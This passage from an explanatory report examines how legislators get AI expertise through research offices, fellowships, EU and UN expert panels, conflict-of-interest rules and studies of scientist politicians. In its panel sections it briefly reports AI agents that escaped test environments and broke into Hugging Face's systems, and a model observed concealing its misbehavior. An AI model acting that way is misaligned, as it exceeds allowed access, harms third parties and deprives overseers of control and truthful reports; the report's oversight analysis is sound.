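Those two statements are hard to reconcile. If people know too little about how the models work, why is he confident that the models won't kill us? He may have a good answer, but a member has to notice the tension to ask for it. Doing so requires attention and another minute of time, but no knowledge of machine learning.

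Several members also worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected customers because of its apparent ability to get past the defenses of banks and government agencies. Members could usefully have asked who outside the company had tested that claim, and how. AP doesn't mention anyone asking this, though a short news story leaves out most of a discussion.

The roundtable shows that chairs don't fully control what members discuss. But because members raised so many different worries in one session, the panel probably answered most of them only once, and testing an expert's claim usually takes a second or third question on the same point.

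### Research services and technology assessment offices

Members can prepare for such sessions with help from permanent offices, some of which also give private briefings.

| Office | Who directs it | Who does the work | An example of its work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service | A director appointed by the Librarian of Congress | Its own analysts, lawyers and librarians | Reports on AI policy and bills |
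| Technology assessment team of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | The head of GAO, who serves a single 15-year term | More than 100 staff | Assessments of how developers train generative AI and of its environmental effects |
| UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) | A board of MPs, peers, outside scientists and parliamentary officials | A small staff, with doctoral students on placements | A 2024 briefing on the policy implications of AI |
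| European Parliament's STOA panel | Members of the Parliament | Mostly outside researchers under contract | A 2022 study on auditing the data behind automated decisions |
| France's OPECST | 18 deputies and 18 senators | The legislators themselves, with staff and a scientific council | A 2024 report on generative AI by two senators and a deputy |
| Germany's TAB | The Bundestag's research committee | Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and partners | A 2023 study of ChatGPT |

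The Congressional Research Service answers questions from any member, often confidentially and within days, and doesn't recommend policies. GAO's team writes longer assessments and prioritizes requests from committee leaders over those from ordinary members. The team had 49 staff in 2019 and has grown since. It took over some of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed in 1995. POST is best known for POSTnotes, which are briefings of a few pages that outside experts review before publication, but a general briefing on AI won't cover last week's evaluation of a new model.

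At OPECST, unlike the others, the legislators themselves interview the scientists and sign the reports, advised by a council of about two dozen researchers. A deputy who has spent months asking AI developers how their systems work has had a chance to acquire some interactional expertise, which they can use later in a debate or a hearing. A legislator who only receives a finished report gets less practice. The disadvantage is that few legislators take part, since the 36 members are only about 4% of the French parliament.

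Germany's office can work quickly compared with similar bodies. It released its study of ChatGPT six months after the chatbot's launch, making the Bundestag one of the first parliaments with a study of generative AI, according to Transformer. But a developer may replace a model within six months, so studies from these offices are more useful for teaching members how tests work than for telling them what the latest system can do.

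The Congressional Research Service has tried to speed up its briefings by having AI write bill summaries, which are backlogged. It tested six models over two years on about 1,000 bills, and less than 3% of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met*. The service's director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee that she needs $1.6 million a year for more specialized models and five technical staff.

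This result is weaker evidence about current AI than it seems. The leading models changed several times during those two years, so the newest one tested may have done much better than the overall figure. Summaries also had to be accurate, coherent, relevant and objective, so one with correct facts could still fail because it left out an important provision. The finding does support Donfried's recommendation to keep a human editor.

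Congressional offices are already using AI without waiting for better results. One of Representative Anna Paulina Luna's amendment summaries went to the House Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" in it, referring to Anthropic's AI model. The day before Donfried testified, Luna said that "most staff" use AI. If staff use such tools to prepare for a hearing on AI, an AI company's product is helping to brief the legislators who oversee that company. Nobody has shown that this biases the briefings, but a committee should at least know when it happens.

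### A machine-learning researcher in the Senate

Technical fellowships place scientists and engineers in a member's own office for about a year. An outside organization recruits the fellows and usually pays them. TechCongress places technologists with members of Congress, and Horizon places specialists in both Congress and federal agencies. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs an older program for scientists of all kinds. Critics object that some of these programs have links to the technology industry.

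Kiri Wagstaff, who has a doctorate in computer science, worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory from 2003 to 2022, where she worked on machine learning for space exploration and helped operate a Mars rover. In August 2023 she joined a group of six AI specialists that the AAAS sent to Congress at short notice. She received an offer three days after her interview and flew to Washington 12 days later, according to her account, *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2026). She worked in the office of Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, where she analyzed AI bills, met companies and constituents, trained staff to use AI and developed ideas for new laws.

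One of these became a bill to teach the public what AI can and can't do. Wagstaff had written research papers, but never a bill. Her main example of the problem was a pair of lawyers who hadn't realized that a chatbot could invent court cases. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write a national strategy and run a public campaign.

She then had to find a Republican to lead the bill with Kelly, preferably one on the Senate Commerce Committee, which would consider it. Wagstaff (2025) recalls in *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* that some offices were busy with other AI topics, and one asked whether the bill could cost nothing. Mike Rounds of South Dakota agreed to lead it, and the two senators introduced it in July 2024. It didn't become law. In May 2025 four senators reintroduced it, combined with a similar bill. The new version included a five-year campaign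 but no national strategy or funding, and that July it was still before the Commerce Committee.

Wagstaff used her knowledge to help decide what the bill contained, but its progress depended on finding a partner, getting the committee's attention and keeping the cost down. A second doctorate in the office wouldn't have changed that. She describes working on a law but doesn't describe preparing Kelly to question a developer. The same skills should carry over, since someone who can analyze an AI bill can also explain what is missing from a company's test results. But hers is one fellow's account of her own work, given in talks that encourage other scientists to get involved.

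The AAAS had 36 congressional fellows for about 90 openings, so most openings went unfilled. Fellows also usually leave after a year or so, and the office loses much of their knowledge unless it hires them permanently.

During Wagstaff's year, the Senate also tried briefing members through nine "AI Insight Forums" in late 2023. At each forum, senators and their staff met more than 20 experts from companies, universities, unions and civil society, compared with about three witnesses at an ordinary hearing. Senators heard a wider range of views, but the meetings were closed, so outsiders couldn't check what the experts had told the senators.

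### Trade secrets and classified material

A company normally can't refuse a congressional subpoena just because the documents contain trade secrets. But most requests to AI developers are not subpoenas, so the company chooses what to send. Developers also resist publishing such information. According to Wagstaff, xAI has challenged a California law that makes developers describe their training data, arguing that it would expose proprietary information. Independent testing doesn't fully solve the problem, because the tester may have promised confidentiality. OpenAI reviewed METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol for this reason. A committee can ask to see the removed material in private, but only if its members know that something is missing.

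Classified material is likely to matter more as governments test AI for dangerous capabilities. The presidential order that Ogles discussed in June 2026 requires three departments to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. Members of Congress don't need a security clearance, but the executive branch largely decides which of them see which results. In the UK, the Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the intelligence agencies, and MPs on the science committee have no routine access to the secret material it sees.

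Secrecy also limits whom members can consult. Congressional staff need a clearance to see classified material, which a fellow on a one-year placement may not have, and a member can't take a classified result to a university for a second opinion. In a classified briefing on an AI model's abilities, members may therefore have to rely on their own knowledge.

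## How are expert panels on AI chosen, and whom do they advise?

An expert panel can spend months on a question that a committee has to cover in an afternoon, and one AI panel can request company documents that legislators may never see. But the main panels advise governments and regulators. Legislators can read what these panels publish but usually can't ask them to study a particular question.

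### The three main panels

The EU's scientific panel of independent experts helps enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to give every country the same account of the evidence. An expert advisory panel comments on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, a research review that governments commissioned at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England.

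| | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel | Advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | The European Commission, from people who apply | The Secretary-General proposes names after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them | Each participating government or organization nominates one person |
| Seats | 60, the legal maximum | 40 | More than 30 |
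| Required expertise | A PhD or equivalent experience, scientific impact, and expertise in at least one of eight areas | Outstanding expertise in AI or a related field | Left to whoever nominates |
| Ties to AI companies | No job or contract with an AI provider during the term; members declare other interests publicly | Members disclose conflicts of interest | No ban |
| Balance by country | One to three members from each country in the European Economic Area, who fill at least 80% of seats | At most two members with the same nationality or employer | One member per country |
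| Balance by gender | Preference for the underrepresented gender between equal candidates | A general aim | Left to whoever nominates |
| Term | Two years, renewable | Three years | Tied to an edition of the report |
| Powers | Sends alerts to the regulator and can ask it to obtain company documents | Publishes reports and briefs | Comments on drafts |
| Whom it advises | The Commission's AI Office and national regulators | UN member states | The report's chair, who writes for governments |
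| Main work in 2026 | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that escaped their test environments | A preliminary report and a brief on one such escape | The report's second edition |

The EU rules are the most detailed. The AI Act (*Article 68*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires expertise in AI, independence from AI providers and an ability to work diligently and objectively. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) adds the limits on numbers and nationality. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) lists the eight areas of expertise, which include testing what models can do, cyberattacks, loss of control and measuring the computing power used in training. These requirements are much more specific than a STEM background. A chemist who had studied how AI might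 help with chemical weapons could qualify, but a background in chemistry alone would not be enough.

Zenner (2025), who advises a member of the European Parliament and worked on the AI Act, criticized the national quotas in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*. He said member states forced the quotas on the Commission, and he doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert ready for the job.

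The European Commission filled the quotas anyway. On its list, 49 of the 60 members are citizens of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), one more than the minimum. Liechtenstein is the only one of these countries without a member. But the quotas are based on citizenship, so a country's expert can work anywhere. According to Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l’AI*, one of the three Italians works in Italy and the other two are at Oxford and Cambridge. One of the two Lithuanians, Mantas Mazeika, is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit (CAIS 2026). The panel therefore probably lost less expertise to the quotas than Zenner feared, though outsiders can't compare the members with the rejected applicants.

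Quotas by citizenship also don't guarantee a mix of institutions. According to the University of Cambridge, the panel includes three current and two former members of one Cambridge research center, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. One of the current members, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is the panel's choice for chair. The UN's limit of two people per employer is meant to prevent this kind of concentration.

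The UN panel defines expertise more broadly. One co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, is a computer scientist, and the other, Maria Ressa, is a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against. Yet according to the panel's report, cited in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), the country has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

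That preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026 and covered seven areas, including AI science, the economy, security and human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A fuller one should follow in 2027. Ressa told reporters that the panel required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding. A legislator can therefore put more weight on the report than on a single witness, but the report may leave out a risk that experts still dispute. The panel warned that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

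The UN panel can also work faster. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published a brief on the incident about two months later. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) describes three conditions that researchers had long warned could lead to loss of control: a goal that people did not intend, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Bengio said that all three had come together in a real system. The brief doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat the uncertainty as reassuring. A committee could ask a developer which of the three conditions it has since removed and how it knows.

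Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report and sits on the EU panel. Each body has dozens of other members, but by Goldman's reasoning, the same warning from all three deserves less weight than it would if they were independent.

### How the EU panel raises an alarm

The EU panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model that the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, has to consider. The regulation and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) describe how it works:

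1. Members have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the law's test for "systemic risk". A model meets the test if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.
2. They draft the alert, and they don't need the AI Office's permission to start. The draft must contain the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and the members' reasons.
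3. If the work requires company documents, the rapporteur (the member in charge of the task) can ask the AI Office to obtain them, provided that at least a third of the panel, or 20 members, agree. The AI Office weighs the request against the protection of trade secrets and can refuse.
4. The panel votes. An alert needs a majority of all members, which is 31 of 60.
5. The AI Office has two weeks to process the alert. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only when that arrives.
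6. The AI Office closes the alert or takes action. Before acting, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then demand information from the company, evaluate the model, or request measures that go as far as withdrawing the model from the EU market.

Suppose some members worry about the tendency to conceal misbehavior that METR saw in GPT-5.6 Sol, and the AI Office obtains OpenAI's internal records for them. Only the rapporteur and, normally, two contributors may read those records. The other 57 members would have to vote largely on their colleagues' account, which they couldn't fully check. Legislators also rely on testimony they can't fully check, but with far less background knowledge.

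The voting rule also makes alerts harder to pass when members have conflicts of interest. The Commission can require such members to abstain, but an alert still needs 31 votes, so each abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If ten members had to abstain, an alert would need support from 62% of the remaining 50.

Members also have more incentive to answer the AI Office's questions than to issue an alert. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks the AI Office has requested, but not members who prepare an alert on their own initiative. The regulation also doesn't require the AI Office to give reasons when it closes an alert, although the office has to explain why it refuses a request for documents.

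The Commission had planned to rely on these alerts between August 2025 and August 2026, before it gained its full powers of investigation, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex. But it didn't appoint the members until 1 June 2026, so there was no panel to send alerts for ten of those twelve months.

The panel's most visible work so far has been helping the AI Office question developers. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies for all cases in which a model had breached containment, and asked whether any had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. The Commission's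 account of the panel's meeting on 23 November mentions no qualified alert.

The companies are legally required to report serious incidents, and they had reported some. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the European Commission had learned of others from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Experts can help a regulator ask for the right information, but the company may not have it.

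### How far a parliament can call on these panels

The AI Office can give the EU panel tasks, and national regulators can ask for the panel's help through the AI Office. The European Parliament has no such right. The regulation also doesn't require the AI Office to tell Parliament about an alert, although the office must tell the member states before acting on one. A parliamentary committee can invite a panel member to testify, as it can invite any expert, but the member must keep confidential what they learned from company documents.

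The European Parliament can still question the Commission. It has a working group on the AI Act whose co-chairs regularly report back to committee. They could ask how many alerts the AI Office has received, how many it has closed, and why it closed them. Members can ask this without scientific training, as long as they know the alerts exist.

National parliaments have even less access to the other two panels. The UN panel reports to member states, whose diplomats sit in the General Assembly, and the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report gives comments to the report's chair. Neither panel takes questions from national committees, so legislators get the same published documents as everyone else. These may still be the best help available in a country without a technology assessment office. According to The National, the UN panel warned that many countries can't independently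 evaluate the most advanced systems.

### Advisory committees in the United States

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most outside panels that advise the president or federal agencies. It requires each panel's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work the panel has to do, and it generally requires open meetings. It sets no scientific qualifications for members and doesn't cover panels that Congress convenes to advise itself.

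Congress can require the panels it creates to report to it. A law it passed in 2020 set up the National AI Advisory Committee to advise the president and send reports to congressional committees. The Commerce Department appointed the first members in 2022, including James Manyika of Google, Jack Clark of Anthropic, professors and a labor representative. A balance rule therefore allows companies to have seats, as long as others have seats too. Officials decide which points of view matter, and judges have disagreed about how far courts can enforce the rule.

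State legislators often have closer access to experts. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found in *Regulating AI* that 31 of the 50 states had set up a committee, task force or working group on AI, under either the legislature or the governor. Some of these bodies include both experts and politicians. The Texas council that reported in 2024 reserved seats for a state representative, a state senator, a professor of ethics and a professor of AI systems. California's governor instead asked a working group of outside experts for advice on frontier models.

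Migineishvili and colleagues then analyzed the reports that 18 of the states had published. They coded the benefits and risks in each one and compared the risks with a large catalog drawn from academic research. The reports gave more attention to benefits than to risks, which they tended to discuss briefly and in general terms.

This doesn't show that the committees misjudged AI. The researchers compared them with scholars of human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology, and acknowledge that neither group has an ideal view. A committee that advises state agencies on how to use AI also has good reason to discuss its benefits. Because the study covers every kind of AI, we can learn little from it about how well states understand the dangers of the most capable systems.

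Migineishvili and colleagues also cite earlier research that found that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. The committees may have contributed, but states that already want to regulate AI are also more likely to set up committees.

### Experience or independence

The people who know most about how developers build and test frontier models usually work for those developers or have recently left. Appointing them to a panel risks its capture by the industry, but without them the panel may not notice what a company has left out of its account.

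The EU bars people who currently work for an AI provider from its expert panel but admits those who used to. Panel members Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton previously worked at OpenAI. Applicants had to declare their jobs, consulting work and research funding from the past five years, along with current investments, patents and the interests of close relatives. The Commission publishes members' declarations. If it decides that a declared interest creates a conflict, it can reject the applicant, or appoint them but exclude them from particular meetings and votes.

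These rules leave some gaps:

- The ban covers the expert's own contracts, but the important tie may belong to the expert's employer. Hjalmar Wijk, another member, has worked at METR, which depends on developers for access to unreleased models. Members must declare support that their research organization receives, but the regulation doesn't forbid it.
- The regulation bans a contract with a provider "which could affect their independence". The Commission could therefore decide that some contracts are harmless.
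- The ban lasts only as long as the term. A member can take a job with an AI company the day after leaving, and one who hopes to do so has a reason not to offend it.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties wanted a much stricter approach. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter sent to the Commission before it wrote the detailed rules, the council's Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan argued that AI companies had spent so heavily on universities and think tanks that the Commission could not manage conflicts of interest and had to eliminate them. They also warned that companies would go to court to overturn decisions if the panel didn't look impartial, and cited a successful challenge over a medicine earlier that year.

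The legal risk is a good reason for strict rules, but Shrishak and Ryan were probably too optimistic about finding enough people who meet them. They quoted a senior US antitrust official who said that truly neutral academic experts were increasingly rare, but in the next paragraph they said that the Commission would not find it difficult to assemble an excellent and impartial panel. If neutral experts are that rare, filling 60 seats with them would be hard, especially with national quotas. Their fallback was to put experts with conflicts of interest on the AI Act's advisory forum, a separate body in which industry already has seats.

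Zenner points out that the best AI researchers often have research grants, testing contracts or policy work from industry. He thinks these ties are acceptable if the panel has enough members without them and is impartial as a group. His argument works better for a vote of 60 people, where one biased member makes little difference, than when three people read the company's documents and tell the rest what is in them. The regulation partly addresses this problem by allowing the Commission to consider conflicts of interest when it chooses a rapporteur.

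The other panels have made different compromises. The UN panel relies on disclosure, and some of its members work for large technology companies. These members serve in a personal capacity and don't represent their employers, but they still depend on them for a salary. The International AI Safety Report invites companies to comment on drafts, but its independent writers decide what to change. The comments give the writers access to company knowledge, though the companies still choose what to reveal.

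A legislative committee already hears from companies as witnesses, so independent testers and former employees would probably add more to a panel than current employees would. However, many former employees have signed confidentiality agreements and may be unable to share what they know. Their knowledge also goes out of date. EU panel members can't work for a developer during their two-year term, so by the end of it any inside experience they have will be at least two years old, and the developers will have replaced their models several times.

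## Do politicians with scientific training act differently?

National legislators usually can't put questions to the main expert panels on AI, so their own knowledge matters more. Researchers have studied the minority of politicians who have scientific training, looking at which bills they propose, how they vote and, for mayors, how many people in their towns died during the pandemic.

### Bills in the House of Commons

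A private member's bill comes from an individual MP, not the government. Few become law, but MPs usually choose the subject themselves, so these bills are a fair sign of what they want Parliament to discuss.

In *MPs with both an educational and occupational background in STEM*, Myers and Coffé (2021) compared the private members' bills that MPs with and without a STEM background proposed in the 2015–17 Parliament. They counted health professions as STEM and adjusted for party, age, experience and several other differences between MPs.

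MPs with a STEM background were no more likely than others to propose at least one STEM bill. But STEM bills made up 35% of proposals by MPs with both a STEM degree and a STEM job, compared with 25% for MPs without such a background.

An MP can sponsor a bill by presenting it or by co-sponsoring a colleague's. Myers and Coffé found the difference only among co-sponsors, though in the abstract of their journal article, *The impact of a STEM background on MPs’ legislative behaviour*, they say more cautiously that it was "stronger" for them. They suggest that MPs without scientific training may recruit trained colleagues as co-sponsors to make a bill look more expert. If so, the 10-point gap reflects trained MPs' reputation more than their priorities. That reputation could be useful on an AI committee, but a member trained in the wrong field may also have it.

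The results for men and women were very different:

| | Women with a STEM degree | Men with a STEM degree |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of proposing at least one STEM bill | 72% | 30% |
| Share of proposals given to STEM bills | 39% | 12% |

Women with a STEM degree scored higher than other women on both measures, while men with one scored lower than other men. Only 93 MPs, men and women combined, had a STEM degree, so the figures for women must come from a small group.

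Myers and Coffé offer two explanations. The first is that women face more barriers to a scientific career, so those who persist may care more about science. The second is that 38 of the 58 STEM bills concerned the life sciences, mostly health policy, and 13% of the women had worked in that field, compared with 3% of the men. The second explanation matters more for AI because it suggests that members promote the subject they know rather than science in general. A former nurse would then be likely to raise hospital staffing, but no more likely than a lawyer to raise the testing of AI models.

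The researchers want parties to recruit more candidates with scientific backgrounds and sitting MPs to get more training, according to the University of Bath. Their results are fairly weak support for recruiting more such candidates, because the study measured how often MPs put their names to science bills but not whether the bills were any good.

### Votes on embryo research

In *Political Science?* (2015), Mark Goodwin examined 20 House of Commons votes on the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008, which allowed scientists and clinics to use some new techniques on human embryos and banned or restricted others. Of the 649 MPs who could have voted, 54 had a degree or job in science, technology or medicine.

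After accounting for party, Goodwin found no evidence that scientific training affected how MPs voted, even when parties let them vote as they wished. Trained MPs were also no more likely to turn up, to break with their party or to oppose restrictions on research.

Embryo research is a difficult test because many of the disagreements were moral. A biologist knows more than a lawyer about how an embryo develops, but that doesn't settle what people may do to one. Some votes on AI would raise similar moral questions, such as how much risk the public should accept for faster medical research. A hearing on how a company tests its models involves more factual questions, so scientific training could matter more.

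Goodwin gives another reason for caution in *Do we need more scientists in Parliament?*, an article about the same research. Before the votes, a committee had examined the proposed law at unusual length, and scientifically trained MPs had strongly influenced its recommendations. Other MPs may then have followed them. Suppose trained MPs persuaded enough colleagues to raise support for a clause from 50% to 60% among both trained and untrained MPs. A comparison of the two groups would show no difference, even though the trained MPs had changed the result.

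Ledgerwood (2020), in *STEMM in Parliament*, a post for LSE British Politics and Policy, drew on archived oral history interviews with former MPs and found that a background in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or medicine did not determine who became an advocate for those subjects. She concludes that Parliament should strengthen its science advice instead of calling for more scientist MPs. Such interviews can show that some people without training become advocates and some with training don't, but not whether training makes advocacy more likely.

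### How a close-election comparison works

One MP among 650 rarely changes an outcome alone. But a mayor runs a town, so researchers can study whether towns do better when the mayor has scientific training. Towns that elect scientists may already differ from other towns, though, for example by being richer or having better hospitals.

A close-election comparison (regression discontinuity) is meant to separate the effect of having a scientist as mayor from other differences between towns. When a scientist wins or loses by a few votes, small accidents such as rain on election day may have decided the race. Towns where the scientist barely won should therefore resemble towns where the scientist barely lost, except for the mayor.

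Take six invented towns where a scientist ran against a non-scientist:

| Scientist's margin (percentage points) | Who became mayor | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | Non-scientist | 85 |
| −4 | Non-scientist | 95 |
| −2 | Non-scientist | 105 |
| +2 | Scientist | 100 |
| +4 | Scientist | 115 |
| +6 | Scientist | 130 |

The towns with scientist mayors averaged 115 deaths and the others 95, so scientists seem to have done worse. But within each group, deaths rise with the scientist's margin. Perhaps scientists are most popular in crowded towns, where a virus spreads fastest. To remove that influence, the researcher draws a line through each group and extends it to a margin of zero, where the race would be a tie. The line for non-scientists reaches 115 deaths there, and the line for scientists reaches 85. If m is the scientist's margin, then:

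Effect = (expected deaths as m falls to 0) − (expected deaths as m rises to 0) = 85 − 115 = −30

The estimate is therefore that scientists prevented 30 deaths per 100,000, although their towns had more deaths on average.

With so few towns, one town's count can change the answer. If the town at +2 had recorded 130 deaths instead of 100, the line for scientists would be flat and meet the zero margin at 125 deaths. The same method would then give an estimate of 10 extra deaths caused by scientists. Real studies need many towns close to a tie, and researchers usually check whether the answer holds when they change how close a race has to be.

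A second limitation, which applies even to large studies, is that the method makes the towns alike but not the candidates. Bastos and Sánchez (2024), in *The Effects of Educated Leaders on Policy and Politics*, point out that voters choose a whole "package". A scientist may also be older, richer or more patient than the opponent, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the degree and everything that comes with it.

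### STEM-trained mayors in Brazil

The conference paper *When Science Strikes Back* (Dos Passos and Cubillos, 2023) used this method to study 98 Brazilian municipalities where a STEM-trained candidate came first or second in the 2016 mayoral election. STEM-trained candidates had both a STEM degree and experience in a STEM job, and doctors didn't count. The paper compared the municipalities' COVID-19 deaths and hospitalizations from March to November 2020.

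These are the results from their preferred version, with ranges of 1.96 standard errors on either side of each estimate:

| Per 100,000 people | Estimated effect of a STEM-trained mayor | Approximate 95% range | Municipalities close enough to a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 103 fewer | 25 to 181 fewer | 35 |
| Hospitalizations | 376 fewer | 109 to 642 fewer | 34 |

Three other versions of the analysis gave estimates of between 81 and 141 fewer deaths. They differed in how close the race had to be and whether they adjusted for the mayor's age.

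If the effect is real, it should encourage people who want more scientists in politics generally. Most of the STEM-trained mayors were civil or agroforestry engineers with no special knowledge of epidemics, so they would have had to benefit from something broader, such as a habit of asking for evidence. This is close to what Collins and Evans call referred expertise, and it could also help a former engineer on an AI committee.

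However, the size of the effect is hard to believe. The 98 municipalities averaged only 87 deaths per 100,000. Deaths can't fall below zero, so a STEM-trained mayor could prevent 103 per 100,000 only in a place that would otherwise have had at least that many. Places with STEM-trained mayors averaged 95, more than the 80 in places where the STEM-trained candidate lost, though the difference could easily be chance. As in the invented example, the method can legitimately reverse a difference in averages, but here the reversal depends on lines fitted to about 35 places. The analysis also adjusts for differences between states, which leaves even fewer places to compare within each state.

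Their explanation for the effect has the same problem. They argue that STEM-trained mayors saved lives by adopting more public health measures, and they estimate an increase of 2.19 measures. But other mayors in close races adopted 3.92 on average, so STEM-trained mayors would have adopted 6.11, and the survey asked about only five. For restrictions on public transport, a yes-or-no measure, the estimated increase is 116 percentage points, but the maximum possible is 100. Impossible values can appear when a researcher extends a line beyond a small amount of data, so we shouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers.

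The study also had degree information for only 188 of its 401 candidates. A machine-learning classifier trained on those 188 was used to infer whether the others had a STEM degree. Random errors in the classifier's predictions would tend to hide a real effect rather than create one. But the predictions were based on other characteristics of the candidates, so "STEM-trained" may partly mean "similar to people with STEM degrees".

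The places may also have differed. In close races, those that elected the STEM-trained candidate had illiteracy rates about 4 percentage points lower than those that did not. The paper's main test found this difference consistent with chance, but with 34 places, it could detect only large differences. The effect on deaths was no longer statistically significant when the sample was limited to races closer than 3 points or expanded to include margins of up to about 15 points.

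Dos Passos and Cubillos acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of scientific training from other explanations. People who choose science degrees may already think differently, and intelligence is another possible explanation. They don't conclude that Brazil needs more mayors with scientific backgrounds, because giving politicians research findings directly might achieve the same thing. Their study is weak evidence that such mayors did better in the pandemic, and it doesn't establish by how much.

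### Graduate mayors in Italy

*The Demographic Impact of Leadership* (Mattioli, Minello and Nannicini, 2025) uses far more data, from 2,545 Italian municipalities where one of the top two candidates for mayor had a university degree and the other didn't. The degree could be in any subject, so a literature graduate counted the same as a physics graduate.

They also measured excess deaths instead of relying on official counts of COVID-19 deaths, which depend on how much testing a place does. The amount of testing could itself depend on the mayor. To calculate excess deaths, they used data from before the pandemic to predict how many people would have died in each municipality without it, then subtracted that number from the deaths that occurred.

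In the first wave, from 11 March to 5 May 2020, graduate mayors reduced the chance that a municipality had any excess deaths by 15.5 percentage points, or 22%, from about 70% to about 55%. They reduced the excess death rate by 60 per 100,000 people, or 65%. They had no statistically significant effect in the second wave, from September 2020 to May 2021, or in the first six weeks of 2020, before the virus had spread through Italy. An effect in those six weeks would have suggested that the municipalities already differed before the pandemic.

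Mattioli and colleagues think a mayor's judgment mattered most when the virus was new and higher levels of government gave little guidance. Mayors could restrict movement, close public spaces and tell residents how to avoid infection. By the second wave they had learned from one another, and the national and regional governments were making more of the decisions.

Geography could be part of the explanation. Municipalities that narrowly elected graduates were slightly less likely to be in the north-west and slightly more likely to be in the south. The first wave hit the north much harder, while later waves spread more evenly, so this imbalance could produce an apparent benefit that disappears in the second wave. The imbalance is small enough to be chance, according to the paper. Adding control variables increased the estimated effect, but that estimate used a narrower set of races, so the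 two aren't directly comparable. The effect also persisted without the races in which the candidates differed in gender, age, experience or political orientation as well as education.

The Italian study is therefore much stronger than the Brazilian one, but it provides less evidence about scientific training. It treats a degree as a sign of several traits, including the ability to make decisions under uncertainty. Anyone who wanted legislators with those traits would have no reason to prefer scientists to other graduates.

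### Educated politicians in ordinary years

Outside a crisis, the evidence that educated politicians get better results is weaker. Bastos and Sánchez applied the close-election method to 3,480 races for mayor in Brazil in 2000 and 2004, again comparing graduates in any subject with non-graduates. Graduate mayors spent a larger share of the budget on planning and a smaller share on transport, and primary school classes had about 0.9 fewer pupils under them. But pupils were no less likely to drop out or fall behind, and public health was generally no better.

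Bastos and Sánchez go further and argue that graduate mayors did some harm. Income per person was about 5% lower in the last year of a graduate mayor's term, and diarrhea was more common among young children. The evidence for both findings is weak. The paper reports 74 main estimates, covering 37 measures over the whole term and again in the final year. About seven of the 74 would look significant at the 90% level by chance alone, and ten did. Only the cut in the transport share passed the stricter 99% level. It seems safer to conclude that graduate mayors produced no clear benefit than that they made their towns poorer.

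This may not mean education is useless. Voters in a close race think about equally well of both candidates, so a non-graduate who ties with a graduate probably has other strengths, such as years of running a business. Bastos and Sánchez therefore think they were comparing two groups of skilled people who had gained their skills in different ways. The same applies to the Italian mayors, but there the graduates still did better.

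Carnes and Lupu (2016) also found little benefit from politicians' degrees, and they question the common use of degrees to measure ability. Mattioli and colleagues reply that this research covers routine times and that decisions work differently in a crisis. That would reconcile most of the results, including those of Bastos and Sánchez. But the evidence for a crisis effect comes mainly from one pandemic, and in Italy the effect lasted for only one wave.

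### One trained member as a source for colleagues

Most of these comparisons would miss any help a trained legislator gives to colleagues. Goodwin raised this possibility about the embryology committee, and researchers at Rutgers University in New Jersey are trying to apply the idea to AI.

Rutgers' *Role of State Legislators with STEM Backgrounds in Advancing Evidence-Informed AI Legislation* (2024) describes a project led by Anna Dulencin and Itzhak Yanovitzky. They build on Bogenschneider and Bogenschneider (2020), which they cite as showing that state legislators with STEM degrees often champion evidence-based policies and act as trusted sources of scientific information for their colleagues. Think tanks and expert panels try to do the same from outside the legislature, but a fellow legislator already knows these colleagues and sees them routinely.

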